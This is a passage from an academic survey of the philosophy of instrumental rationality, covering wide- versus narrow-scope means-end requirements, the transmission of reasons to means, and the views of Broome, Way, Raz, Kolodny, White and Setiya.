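Another way to soften the narrow form is to say that someone who intends an end merely has *a reason* to intend the means. Way considers a person at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she has to stand in line for it. She may well have some reason to intend to stand in line, even if she ought to be somewhere else. But having a reason doesn't explain what is wrong with intending to ride and not intending to stand in line. People fail to act on reasons all the time, and there is usually nothing wrong with that, because they have better reasons to do something else.

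Philosophers have also tried limiting the narrow form to permissible ends, so that it does not apply to Zach. *Willing the End Means Willing the Means* objects that a permissible end can require immoral means. Suppose a parent intends to get her child's favourite toy for a birthday. Unknown to her, the toy is out of stock, and the only way to get one is to steal it. If rationality requires people to will whatever means their permissible ends in fact require, it requires her to will a theft.

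A version that mentioned only the means she *believes* necessary would avoid this result as long as she didn't know about the shortage. Once she found out, one could say that her end was no longer permissible. A worse problem is that the limit to permissible ends doesn't explain Zach's incoherence. His end was never permissible, yet he is plainly incoherent if he intends to hire an assassin without intending to pay.

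### What the wide form leaves open

In the wide form, rationality requires Zach not to have the plan and the belief without intending to pay. In symbols, the requirement is equivalent to R(¬(E ∧ B ∧ ¬M)). He can satisfy it by intending to pay, no longer intending to hire the assassin, or no longer believing that he has to pay.

It doesn't follow from this that Zach must intend to pay, even though E and B are true of him. Each of the three letters can be true or false, which makes eight combinations. The wide form forbids only the one in which E and B are true and M is false. He would satisfy the requirement in any of the other seven, and in three of those he doesn't intend to pay. Those three remain permitted even though he now has the end and the belief, because the requirement limits which combinations he may be in and doesn't depend on which one he is in now.

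To detach R(M) from the wide form, one would need a further rule: if *p* is true, and rationality requires that *q* be true if *p* is, then rationality requires that *q* be true. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this rule factual detachment and report that it is widely rejected. Similar rules fail in ordinary life. A museum might require that visitors stay out of the galleries if they are carrying drinks. It doesn't follow that a visitor carrying a coffee must stay out, because she can finish it first.

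If rationality also required Zach to have his end and his belief, he could satisfy all these requirements only by intending to pay. But nothing requires him to want his wife murdered, so under the wide form he is free to give up the plan.

The narrow form would also be harsh on the Heyneman who woke up to an offer of sponsorship and believed that paying was his only way in. As long as he still intended the end and held that belief, it would require him to intend a payment he couldn't afford.

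### Why Broome denies that intentions are reasons

If Zach's intention isn't a reason to pay, it can be hard to see why it matters at all. In *Normative requirements*, Broome (1999) argues that philosophers have overlooked a kind of normative relation that differs from being a reason. He holds that correct reasoning follows requirements of this kind.

Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, applies the distinction to decisions. Suppose someone has no good case for moving to Lisbon and decides to move there anyway. If her intention were a reason, moving might become what she ought to do merely because she had decided to do it. Broome thinks this can't be right. Her decision may have effects that give her reasons to move, for instance if she tells her landlord and he finds a new tenant, but those reasons come from the changed facts.

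On Broome's view, intending an end puts a person under a requirement that is strict but relative. It is strict because, unlike a reason, it can't be outweighed. Someone who intends to move but doesn't intend the means she believes necessary has violated it, however good her excuse. It is relative because it only relates her attitudes to one another, and it doesn't imply that moving, or any step towards it, is worth doing.

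This also explains how a decision can matter when reasons don't settle what to do. Someone choosing between medicine and music might find that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good either. Deciding on medicine doesn't give her a reason that makes it the better choice. According to Broome, she must still act on her intention unless she deliberately repudiates it. She can repudiate it without a reason, but she can't just let it lapse. Under Bratman's demand for stability, she would be less free to change her mind.

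The distinction blocks an argument that once made it seem more plausible that reasons come from desires. Its premise is that people are irrational if they don't intend what they believe to be the means to their ends. The supposed conclusion is that they must be failing to respond to a reason, and that ends therefore create reasons. In an example that Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If the argument were sound, Jo would have a strong reason to use the cleaver. Darwall accepted in 1983 that someone like Jo would be irrational not to intend to use it, but denied that this irrationality had to consist in ignoring a reason, since it could simply be incoherence.

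### Ends that cannot be given up

The wide form doesn't require Zach to pay, because he has other ways to become coherent. But some people may not have such alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he can't change either attitude, he can satisfy the wide form only by intending to kill his rival.

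Setiya, building on work by Patricia Greenspan, turns this into an argument against the claim that people ought to be coherent in the wide-scope sense. If the ruler ought to be coherent, and intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to that, then he ought to intend to kill his rival. The argument relies on the transmission principle that if a person ought to do something, she ought to do whatever is necessary for it. The conclusion brings back the problem that Zach raised for the narrow form. Setiya responds by treating means-end coherence as a requirement on belief.

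Way discusses Setiya's example of a smoker who can't stop intending to smoke and can smoke only by buying cigarettes. For readers who doubt that anyone could be unable to give up an intention, Way imagines someone who has the technology to control the smoker's intentions but will use it only if she is about to give up smoking. No one interferes with her intention to smoke, but she couldn't give it up.

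Broome has suggested to Way that the transmission principle is false. Suppose you ought to see the doctor, and you can do so only by taking the day off work. If you took the day off, you would watch television instead of going to the doctor, so it isn't true that you ought to take it off. Way replies that the objection needs only a weaker principle, covering only means that are sufficient as well as necessary. This excludes taking the day off, which isn't sufficient for seeing the doctor, but still covers intending to buy cigarettes, which is sufficient for making the smoker coherent.

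Bratman tries to block the argument before the transmission step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people have a reason to be coherent only because they have a reason to govern themselves. When the ruler can no longer revise his end, he can no longer govern himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there that could transmit to the intention to kill.

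This reply has a drawback, which Bratman acknowledges. The ruler would still be irrational if he didn't intend to kill his rival, but he would have no reason to avoid that irrationality. Brunero raises another problem. Suppose the ruler doesn't know that he can't give up his end, and after careful thought he decides to kill his rival. This looks like self-government, even though he couldn't have decided otherwise. If it is, then on Bratman's view he does have a reason to be coherent, and that reason will transmit to the intention to kill. Bratman could insist that self-government requires a real ability to change one's mind, but he would then have to explain what was missing from the ruler's deliberation.

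Another response is to say only that rationality requires the ruler to be coherent, not that the ruler *ought* to be. A principle about what people ought to do then doesn't apply. Way thinks that this only postpones the problem, because rationality must have something to do with reasons. If someone mistakes petrol for gin, it can be rational for her to intend to take a sip, because what she believes about the glass would give her a good enough reason if it were true. Way suggests that rationality in general depends on apparent reasons like this one. If he is right, someone with no false beliefs and all the relevant information will be rationally required to do something only if she ought to do it, so the problem would return for a perfectly informed smoker.

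### Way's defence

Way answers Setiya by asking what kind of reason people have to be coherent. An *object-given* reason for an attitude comes from what the attitude is about. Evidence for a claim, for example, is an object-given reason to believe it. A *state-given* reason comes from the benefits of having the attitude. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire's money is a state-given reason to intend to drink the toxin, and the illness it will cause is an object-given reason not to.

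State-given reasons transmit from one attitude to another that is a means to it. If it would be good for you to have one intention, and having a second would bring about the first, then the second is useful too. Object-given reasons don't transmit this way. In Way's example, Harry has good reason to give money to charity, but he can't bring himself to intend to give unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues about it. Telling them would only irritate them, and the chance to give comes first, so he could give without telling anyone. He therefore has an object-given reason to intend to give, but none to intend to tell them.

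Way then argues that the reason to be coherent is object-given. The person at the fair shouldn't intend to ride without intending to stand in line, because standing in line is necessary for riding. This fact about rides and queues counts against that combination of attitudes, whether or not being coherent has any benefit. If Way is right, Setiya's argument fails for the same reason that Harry needn't have an object-given reason to intend to tell his colleagues. The smoker has an object-given reason not to intend to smoke without intending to buy cigarettes. She can comply only by intending to buy them, but the reason doesn't transmit to that intention.

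The distinction also helps with a case in which a demon threatens to kill you unless you intend some end and don't intend the means to it. It would seem absurd to say that you ought to be coherent and die. Way says that the threat is a state-given reason for incoherence, and probably the weightier reason overall. The object-given reasons still favour coherence, and only they bear on whether you are rational.

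This defence is weakest in claiming that the reason is object-given. Object-given reasons to intend something usually come from reasons to do it. But if standing in line is necessary for riding, nobody can ride without standing in line, and many philosophers deny that there can be a reason to avoid the impossible. Way replies with the example of a show that starts in an hour, a thousand miles away. You can't see it, so on these philosophers' view you have no reason not to see it. But the fact that you can't see it still seems to be an object-given reason not to *intend* to see it. Even if a billionaire offered you a prize for intending to go, there would be something mistaken about the intention.

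This makes it plausible that such reasons exist, but it is less clear how much they explain, since "because standing in line is necessary for riding" comes close to restating the norm. Way could reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, as they perhaps do when someone asks why evidence is a reason for belief.

### Are all the ways out equally good?

The wide form treats every way of becoming coherent alike. The traveller who intends to be in Geneva by noon can decide to catch the seven o'clock train, give up on arriving by noon, or stop believing she needs that train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these don't seem equally rational. Changing the belief looks worst, and giving up the end can look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

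Schroeder's version of this complaint concerns rationalization. Someone who believes that she ought to do something, but doesn't intend to, might drop the belief because she isn't going to do it anyway. She ends up as coherent as a person who follows her conscience. Similarly, because she can't face getting up, the traveller could persuade herself that there must be a later train.

In *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, Way agrees that rationalization is a vice but denies that the wide form implies otherwise. On the wide form, having the forbidden combination of attitudes makes a person irrational, but avoiding it isn't enough to make her rational. She must also form and revise her attitudes on an appropriate basis. The traveller has a good basis for changing her belief if she checks the timetable and finds an eight o'clock train that arrives in time, but not if she changes it because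 she hates mornings. She may end up with the same attitudes either way.

Way sketches two accounts of what makes a basis appropriate. On the first, moving from one attitude to another should preserve correctness, much as a valid argument preserves truth. On the second, a belief is a good basis for dropping an attitude only if what is believed would, if true, be a reason against that attitude. Her dislike of mornings is not evidence about trains, so it is not a good basis for dropping a belief about them.

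Schroeder thinks that answers of this kind defeat themselves. If another principle forbids the traveller to change her belief, she has fewer ways to become coherent. If a further principle forbids her to give up her intention to go to Geneva, she can become coherent only by intending to catch the train, and the wide form then requires the same thing as the narrow one. Way replies that his principles forbid her only to drop an attitude *for a bad reason*, so she can still give up the trip because the meeting isn't worth the early start. In some cases she may have no rational way to give up either attitude. Rationality might then require her to intend to catch the train, but this isn't implausible in the way that a similar requirement is for Zach, whose end is crazy.

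Kolodny raises a different objection, about reasoning. He holds that a wide-scope requirement is genuine only if someone who violates it can reason her way out of the violation in each direction. The traveller can reason from her end and her belief to an intention to catch the train. To go the other way, she would have to reason from not intending to catch the train to giving up her end or changing her belief. But reasoning starts from attitudes a person has, so she can't reason from an intention she lacks.

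Way thinks this test is too demanding. Suppose the traveller knows from the timetable that no other train will do. Her belief is rational, even though it is part of an incoherent combination. Kolodny's test would make the requirement depend on whether she could rationally drop what she knows, and nobody should have to be able to do that. Principles about good and bad bases don't make the wide form redundant either, because the traveller may have a good basis for each of her attitudes and still be irrational if she doesn't intend to catch the train.

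Broome answers the complaint about symmetry in much the same way, but his answer may conflict with his view that rationality consists in satisfying requirements rather than in responding correctly to reasons. *Rational Requirements and Reasoning* (2014) argues that Broome's solution to the symmetry problem presupposes that responding correctly to reasons is part of rationality. Way can accept this, because he already explains rationality in terms of apparent reasons. To keep his view, Broome would have to say which ways of revising attitudes are appropriate without mentioning reasons.

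## Do reasons pass from ends to means without any coherence requirement?

If reasons settle which ways of becoming coherent are appropriate, perhaps they can also explain what is wrong with being incoherent. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny think they can. In their view, people often have reason to take the means to their ends, because the ends are often worth pursuing, but have no additional reason to make their ends, beliefs and intentions fit together.

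### Raz's Facilitative Principle

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, starts from reasons rather than intentions. Under his Facilitative Principle, a person who has an undefeated reason to do something has reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the plans open to her that would facilitate it. A reason is undefeated if no competing reason outweighs or otherwise defeats it. Someone with an undefeated reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive, take the train, take the bus or beg a lift from a friend, but not to do more than one of these.

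The principle applies whatever a person intends. Raz supports it with the case of Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She ought to feed the child, and it would be very odd to say that she has no reason to buy food just because feeding him isn't one of her ends. Like Broome, Raz denies that intending an end is itself a reason to take the means. Any reason Heyneman had to sponsor the forum therefore came from the value of speaking there, not from the fact that speaking there was his goal.

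A person can have reason to do something without having reason to take steps towards it. Suppose she has time for only one of three good films, and two are equally good and better than the third. According to Raz, she has reason to buy a ticket for either of the two but not for the third, although it is still worth seeing. A plan also needs a reasonable chance of working. Someone with reason to visit her grandmother on Easter Island today has no reason to buy a plane ticket if a strike has stopped all flights.

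None of this explains what is wrong with a woman who has decided to buy a car, knows she can't buy it without making an offer, and has no intention of ever making one. If the car is a bad buy, the Facilitative Principle gives her no reason to make an offer, yet she is plainly irrational. Raz argues that she is malfunctioning, because her capacity to respond to what she takes to be reasons has failed, much as someone's eyesight might fail. She may end up better off without the car, but only by luck.

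Even if this failure leaves her with a faulty combination of attitudes, Raz denies that this gives her a reason to make them coherent. He argues that people have no reason to avoid even contradictory beliefs as such. A person who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs learns that at least one of them is false. But she already knew that some of her beliefs were false, and she can't tell from the contradiction which to drop. In the ancient paradox of the heap, taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although taking away enough of them must. Most people keep the beliefs that generate the paradox, and Raz thinks they are right to. He takes the same view of conflicts among intentions.

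Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that taking the means to our ends is part of functioning well, but thinks that this doesn't capture the full normative significance of the principle that we should take those means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one might think so because people who notice that they are incoherent feel some pressure to change their attitudes, and advise others in the same position to change theirs. Poor eyesight is also a failure to function well, but learning about it from an optician doesn't put anyone under pressure to see better.

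### Kolodny's error theory

*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* describes how Raz's doubts about means and ends turned out to be special cases of broader doubts about coherence, which Kolodny develops. Kolodny asks what reason there could be to be coherent as such. Such a reason would have to bear on beliefs and intentions at once, but reasons for belief are evidence, while reasons for action concern what is worth doing. He doubts that even a general tendency to be coherent is useful, because people can become coherent by changing their attitudes for the worse.

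He therefore proposes an error theory, which treats a common judgement as mistaken and explains why people make it. Whenever someone is means-end incoherent, at least one of the following is true:

- she ought not to intend the end;
- she ought not to believe that the end requires her to intend the means; or
- she ought to intend the means.

Zach intends to hire an assassin but doesn't intend to pay him. He ought not to intend to hire an assassin at all. A patient who intends to get over an infection, but doesn't intend to take the only drug that would cure it, presumably ought to intend to take it. A traveller who believes she has to decide to catch the seven o'clock train, when the timetable in her hand lists a later one that would do, ought to drop that belief. In each case a particular attitude goes against the person's reasons, and observers mistake this for a fault in the combination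 of attitudes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs an argument that this is always so. Suppose that the traveller's intention to reach Geneva and her belief about the train are each permissible.

1. If someone is considering whether something is true, and it isn't the case that she ought not to believe it, then she ought to believe it. So the traveller ought to have her belief about the train.
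2. If it isn't the case that someone ought not to intend an end, then she ought to intend it. So the traveller ought to intend to reach Geneva.
3. People ought to intend only what they ought to do. So she ought to reach Geneva.
4. If someone ought to achieve an end, and ought to believe that she will do so only if she intends a certain means, then she ought to intend the means. So the traveller ought to intend to catch the train.

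If the argument works, an incoherent person with a sound end and a sound belief is always at fault for not intending the means. The second and fourth steps are the doubtful ones, because an end may be permissible without being required, and even when people ought to pursue an end, that "ought" may not always carry over to the means.

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny explains the pressure people feel to be coherent. An incoherent person can usually tell that she is incoherent, and if the error theory is right, she can also tell that one of her attitudes ought to change. She should therefore form a view about which one. Suppose the traveller concludes that she ought to catch the train. A friend who calls her irrational for not intending to catch it is pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do, not giving her a new reason. Kolodny calls this the Transparency Account, because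 the requirement seems binding when she looks through it to the reasons she believes she has.

She may be wrong about those reasons. If the meeting in Geneva has been cancelled and nobody has told her, she may have no reason to catch the train, but she will feel the same pressure. Kolodny concludes that rational requirements only appear to have authority over us.

This explanation relies on a requirement to follow one's own judgement about one's reasons, which looks like another coherence requirement. Kolodny can apply the Transparency Account to this requirement too, and say that it also only appears to have authority. Kiesewetter objects to such views. According to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, he finds it unclear what it means to posit requirements that people may have no reason to obey.

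### Do reasons transmit to every means?

Raz and Kolodny both rely on reasons passing from ends to means. For necessary means, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three principles:

- If a person *ought* to achieve an end, she ought to take the means.
- If she has a reason to achieve the end, she has an *equally strong* reason to take the means.
- If she has a reason to achieve the end, she has *some* reason to take the means.

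Replacing "necessary" with "sufficient" gives three more principles, which are easier to challenge. Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska and could either fly there or sail free of charge on a merchant ship. If the flight costs more than the job pays, she ought not to fly. She may still have some reason to fly, which the price outweighs. But Broome gives the example of a man who could relieve his hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, and it is hard to believe that he has even a weak reason to kill himself. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, imagine a president who could cure a mild headache by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others.

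Raz and Schroeder reply that the president does have a reason to launch the missile, but that it sounds odd to mention a reason when others so heavily outweigh it. Kiesewetter and Gertken object that the reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings massively outweigh the reason to save one other painting, but it doesn't sound odd to say that there is a reason to save the one. And even if we make it clear that we are asking about any reason at all, however weak, the headache still seems to give the president no reason to launch the missile.

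Necessary means can be just as objectionable. In one example, a college's reforms need unanimous approval, and an old don resists every change. If killing him is the only way to improve college policy, and reasons transmit to necessary means, then anyone with a reason to improve the policy has a reason to kill him. The principle about what people *ought* to do avoids this result. If improving the policy requires murder, then it isn't true that anyone ought to improve it, so there is no "ought" to transmit to the killing.

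If reasons pass from ends to both necessary and sufficient means, there is a reason to do everything. Suppose someone has a reason to post a letter. She can't post it without either posting it or robbing a bank. So doing at least one of the two is a necessary means, and she has a reason to do at least one of them. Robbing a bank is sufficient for doing at least one of them, so she has a reason to rob a bank. Ryan Millsap showed that the same argument works for any action.

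Kiesewetter and Gertken suggest that a reason for an end is a reason to take *some* means to it, but not necessarily a reason to take each particular means. The president has reason to do something about his headache, and taking the pill is one way to do that. They also accept that there are reasons to take necessary means and the best means. Their view makes sense of Buridan's ass, which supposedly starved between two equally good piles of hay because it had no more reason to eat one than the other. The ass had decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, and eating either would have been a way of doing so.

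Their view also weakens one of Raz's arguments against coherence requirements. Suppose a person has a reason either to give up her end or to take the means. Raz argues that she then has a reason to take the means, because taking them is one way of conforming to the first reason. If so, a reason to be coherent would give Zach a reason to pay the assassin. Kiesewetter and Gertken point out that Raz is assuming that reasons transmit to any means. If a headache isn't a reason to launch a missile, that assumption is false, and a reason to be coherent needn't give Zach a reason to pay the assassin.

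### Professor Procrastinate

Even the principle that people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do has a well-known counterexample. In a case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to review it, and he can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same situation, except that he would very probably write it. It seems clear that Dispatch ought to accept, but much less clear that Procrastinate should.

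In *Transmission Failures*, White sets out and rejects Kiesewetter's two main arguments for the principle. The first concerns the "ought" that settles what to do. Suppose Procrastinate ought to write the review and also ought to decline the commission, and he believes this, though he knows he can't do both. Either he intends to do both, knowing that he can't, or he fails to intend something he thinks he ought to do. Either way, he is irrational just for believing the truth. Kiesewetter finds this absurd and concludes that people must be able to do everything they ought to do.

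His other argument is that a reason for one option is an equally strong reason against any option incompatible with it. For example, a good reason to go to a Radiohead concert is also a reason not to see Portishead at the same time. Omitting a necessary means is incompatible with achieving the end. So if people ought to do what they have most reason to do, they ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do.

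Kiesewetter still has to explain why it seems wrong to take a means that will go to waste. In Broome's example of the doctor's appointment, the patient would take the day off work and then not go. Kiesewetter says that she ought to take the day off, but also ought to make sure that she doesn't take it off if she isn't going to see the doctor. White replies that this second claim is too easy to make true. In the same sense, she ought to make sure that she wears a tinfoil hat if she isn't going to see the doctor, since she can comply with either requirement by seeing the doctor. The claim about the day off therefore doesn't capture what is bad about wasting it.

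White also denies that the patient would be irrational just for believing the truth. She is already irrational, because she can't bring herself to do what she thinks she ought to, and she ought to go to work only because of this. If she firmly decided to see the doctor, it would no longer be true that she ought to go to work.

White challenges the argument from incompatible alternatives with the example of a country doctor. She has two patients in labour, one at higher risk, who live too far apart for her to help both. She is tired and goes home to bed. She can't justify abandoning the lower-risk patient by saying that the other woman needed her more, because she didn't help that woman either. White suggests that a reason for one option counts against another only if the person would be turning down the other *in order to* take the first.

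White's cases make Kiesewetter's principles less obvious, but they don't quite settle what Procrastinate should do. He can write the review, and "I ought to decline, because I won't get round to it" sounds like an excuse. Kiesewetter has continued to defend his view, and he and Gertken maintain that the objections to his principle about incompatible alternatives fail.

The dispute matters because the error theory has to cover every incoherent person. The traveller is an easy case because she intends to reach Geneva, so she would presumably go on to her meeting if she caught the train. But suppose Procrastinate sincerely intends to write the review, knows that he has to decide to accept the commission first, and doesn't intend to accept it. If White is right that he needn't accept, none of these attitudes has to be at fault on its own, yet he is incoherent.

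### Acting for the sake of the end

White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, raises another problem for transmission. In his example, he has a free afternoon and could visit his friend Gilly, who lives north of the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Both are good ways to spend the afternoon, but he has time for only one. If reasons transmit to necessary means regardless of what he intends, he has a reason to cross the river even after he has decided on the exhibition, though crossing would take him away from it.

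Kolodny can explain this without treating intentions as reasons. He thinks a reason for an end gives someone a reason to take a step only if the step has some chance of helping to bring the end about. On his view, the strength of that reason depends on how likely the step is to help. An intention matters because it changes what is likely to happen. Once White intends to see the exhibition, crossing the river is unlikely to lead to an afternoon with Gilly, so he has little reason to cross it.

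White objects that this lets people strengthen their reasons by choosing badly. Suppose visiting Gilly is a much better plan, but White settles on the exhibition anyway. Steps towards the exhibition are now more likely to be useful, so he may have more reason to walk south towards it than north towards Gilly's house. Someone who isn't sure that her plan is a good one shouldn't be able to settle whether it is by predicting that she will carry it out. Kolodny could reply that White still has most reason to change his plan, and that the reason to walk south is only a reason to carry out a bad plan efficiently.

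White proposes that an instrumental reason is a reason to act *for the sake of* the end. If someone has a reason to do one thing, and doing a second is necessary for it, she has a reason to do the second *in order to* do the first. The pleasure of seeing Gilly is a reason to walk north in order to see her, but not a reason just to walk north. White has this reason whatever he intends, but he can't act on it by walking north to get to the exhibition.

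This explains why some excuses fail. Suppose a man skips an important protest and says that if he had gone, he couldn't have visited his mother in hospital. That doesn't justify his absence if he stayed home to watch *Seinfeld* reruns. He had a reason to skip the protest in order to visit her, but that isn't why he skipped it.

An example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson seems to count against this view. A doctor can relieve a dying patient's pain only with a lethal dose of a drug, and the patient wants it. Thomson thinks it would be absurd if the doctor's secret desire for revenge made it impermissible to give the drug. White replies that the doctor has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain, whatever she actually intends. If she gives it for revenge, she hasn't done what she had reason to do. This reply might seem odd to the patient, since he still gets the relief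 that gave her the reason.

White extends his proposal to means that aren't necessary. A person has a reason to take any step in a course of action that would achieve the end, as long as she takes it for that end and the step isn't superfluous. Making a speech at a wedding and then doing the Worm on the dance floor would be sufficient for giving a toast, but the Worm is superfluous. White allows that moral considerations can entirely cancel a reason of this kind, such as the president's apparent reason to launch the missile in order to cure his headache.

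### Ends that are merely permissible

The error theory also has trouble with the many ends that people may pursue but don't have to. Suppose a shopper ought to take a can of beans, and the can on the left is just as good as the can on the right. She intends to take the left one and believes she will take it only if she decides to reach across the shelf, but she doesn't intend to reach across. Her intention to take that can is permissible and her belief is true. It isn't true that she ought to intend to reach across, because she could take the other can. So she is incoherent even though each of her attitudes seems fine on its own.

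One reply is that her intention gives her a small extra reason to take the left can, which breaks the tie. Way, in *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility*, thinks this might work for equally good options, but not for most choices. Someone may have good reasons to go to law school and good reasons to study philosophy, without either set outweighing the other. A slight increase in lawyers' salaries wouldn't settle the choice, and neither would a slight extra reason from having decided on law school.

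Kolodny points out that intentions change what is likely to happen. Once a student has decided on philosophy, studying for the graduate school exam is more likely to pay off than studying for the law school exam. But this doesn't support taking the means to the intended end if there is a sure way of achieving the alternative. Way imagines someone who may permissibly take a holiday or give the money to charity. To take the holiday she has to book a ticket, but she could make the donation by pressing a button. The button is certain to work whatever she intends, so her intention to go on holiday doesn't show that she ought to book a ticket rather than press it. Yet she would still be incoherent if she intended to go on holiday and didn't intend to book.

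Kolodny also argues that someone who intends to take a holiday but doesn't intend to book it should give up the first intention because it is pointless. As long as she doesn't intend to book, it makes her no more likely to take the holiday. Way objects that a person who is incoherent in this way should sometimes take the means instead. On Kolodny's argument, merely failing to intend the means would make it true that she should drop the end, which Way calls "reverse bootstrapping".

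The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more careful argument, that intending neither the holiday nor the means is better than intending only the holiday. Intending both may still be best. But the argument assumes that she ought to know what she doesn't intend, and people can overlook such things. It also gives up the idea that a single attitude is at fault, because it compares combinations of intentions.

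Way thinks the error theory is more plausible for akrasia, which is believing that one ought to do something and not intending to do it. He argues that if the belief is permissible, then plausibly the person ought to do the thing, so she is at fault for not intending to. For means-end incoherence, he relies instead on a reason against intending an end without intending the means. In other work, he explains this reason by the effort that the combination wastes. Someone who intends to take a holiday monitors her progress towards it and stays ready to take further steps, which is wasted effort if she never intends to book.

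### The murderer who becomes coherent

Suppose an employee intends to kill her boss and believes she will do it only if she intends to poison the office coffee, which she doesn't yet intend. She knows she ought to give up the plan, but instead she comes to intend to poison the coffee. She is going against her reasons and her own judgement, yet she now seems to satisfy some requirement she was violating before. The Transparency Account can't explain this, because she doesn't think she has good reason to poison anyone.

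An error theorist might say that the employee has satisfied a requirement that follows from a more important one. If someone ought to post a letter, then in a thin sense they ought to post it or burn it, and burning it satisfies this requirement. Likewise, if the employee ought to give up her plan, she ought to give it up or intend the means. But in the same thin sense, she ought to give up her plan or remain incoherent, so she could also have satisfied a requirement by doing nothing. The error theorist's reply therefore doesn't explain why becoming coherent seems an improvement.

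Raz handles this case better than Kolodny does, because he can say that the employee was malfunctioning as an agent and no longer is, however terrible the result. But he still has to explain why incoherent people feel pressure to change.

Brunero defends coherence by considering when attitudes succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. If the employee's belief about the coffee is true and she doesn't intend to poison it, she won't kill her boss. So as long as she is incoherent, either her belief is false or her intention will fail. The same is true of the shopper, although her end is harmless and each of her attitudes is permissible. Brunero has therefore found a fault in the combination of attitudes that none of them need have on its own. It is less clear that this fault gives people a reason to avoid the combination. The employee's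 failure would be very good, and Raz would say that she has no reason to prevent it.

Alex Worsnip, by contrast, does try to say what reason people have to be coherent. He argues that considerations of coherence are reasons to *deliberate* in certain ways. When the employee thinks about what to do, she has a reason to rule out keeping her plan and her belief without intending to poison the coffee. She can still consider giving up the plan, as her other reasons support. Worsnip's view doesn't imply that she has a reason to poison anyone. It may also answer Kolodny's complaint that no reason could bear on beliefs and intentions at once, because this reason bears on how she deliberates about both.

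Worsnip holds that it is simply fitting to deliberate in a way that respects coherence. This may not satisfy someone who doubts that coherence matters. His view also seems to apply less to people who are incoherent without deliberating, such as a man who intends to build muscle but spends the morning in bed without thinking about exercise.

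## Is means-end coherence a requirement on belief?

Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent, partly because such a reason would have to bear on beliefs and intentions at once. This difficulty would disappear if people who are means-end incoherent always had faulty beliefs and were irrational because of those beliefs. Some philosophers think they are, because they accept cognitivism about instrumental reason, the view that intending involves believing and that means-end coherence therefore derives from requirements on belief.

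Suppose the traveller intends to be in Geneva by noon and, like most people with such plans, believes she will be. She also believes she will get there only if she intends to catch the seven o'clock train. These beliefs imply that she intends to catch it. If she doesn't intend to, either she has failed to draw this conclusion from her own beliefs or she is wrong about what she intends.

Cognitivists can also explain why coherence matters even when people think their ends are bad. Wallace describes someone who decides, against her better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, and tracks down the one shop in town that will sell her one. If she had decided to buy the rum and then not bothered with the shop, she would have been irrational. Cognitivists can explain this because her belief that she can get the rum doesn't depend on thinking it is worth having.

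Setiya's view has stranger consequences for everyday lapses. In a review of Setiya's essay collection *Practical Knowledge*, Lillehammer imagines someone who intends to put the washing liquid by the washing machine but keeps putting it in the fridge. According to Lillehammer, Setiya has to say that this person is either putting the liquid in a bad place or failing to draw obvious conclusions about what his plan requires. On this view, his failure to form and carry out the right intentions isn't essential to his irrationality, though most people would probably mention it first.

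### Setiya's derivation

Setiya's *Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason* (2007) relies on the strong form of the belief thesis, that whoever intends an end believes she will achieve it. The thesis doesn't require anyone to feel infallible, since the traveller can believe she will be in Geneva by noon and still accept that she could be wrong.

The philosopher Yair Levy sets out Setiya's requirement in *Why Cognitivism?* Rationality requires that, if

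- you intend to do E; and
- you believe that you will not do E unless you do M because you now intend to do M;

then you believe that you will do M because you now intend to do M.

The words "because you now intend" have much the same effect as Broome's "up to you" clause and his word "then". They exempt means a person can intend later, and means she expects to happen without her intending them, such as a step someone else will take for her.

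For the traveller, the derivation goes as follows.

1. She intends to be in Geneva by noon.
2. By the strong belief thesis, she believes that she will be in Geneva by noon.
3. She believes that she won't be there by noon unless she catches the seven o'clock train because she now intends to catch it.
4. Rationality requires that, if someone believes one thing and believes that it implies another, she believes the other thing too.
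5. So rationality requires her to believe that she will catch the train because she now intends to catch it, or else to give up one of the beliefs in steps 2 and 3.

Philosophers call the rule in step 4 closure. It has wide scope, so the traveller can satisfy it by giving up a belief instead of adding one. She could stop believing that she will be in Geneva by noon, in which case, by the strong belief thesis, she no longer intends to be there. She could also stop believing that she needs to intend to catch the train, which would remove the incoherence too. The derivation therefore seems to give her the same ways to become coherent as the wide-scope norm does.

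But it only leads her to *believe* that she intends to catch the train, and means-end coherence requires her to intend to catch it. Setiya's practical version of the requirement has the same two conditions, but it ends with "then you now intend to do M". To derive it from the version about belief, he needs a premise about self-knowledge. A cognitivist might claim that nobody can believe that she intends something without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Setiya chooses a weaker premise, on which such a false belief is possible but irrational in this context. If he is right, a traveller who keeps her end and her belief about the train can satisfy all the requirements on her beliefs only by intending to catch the train.

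### Intending without expecting to succeed

Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home. He knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go on autopilot and ride straight home. He doesn't believe that he will stop, but he doesn't believe that he won't, either. If he really intends to stop, the strong belief thesis is false.

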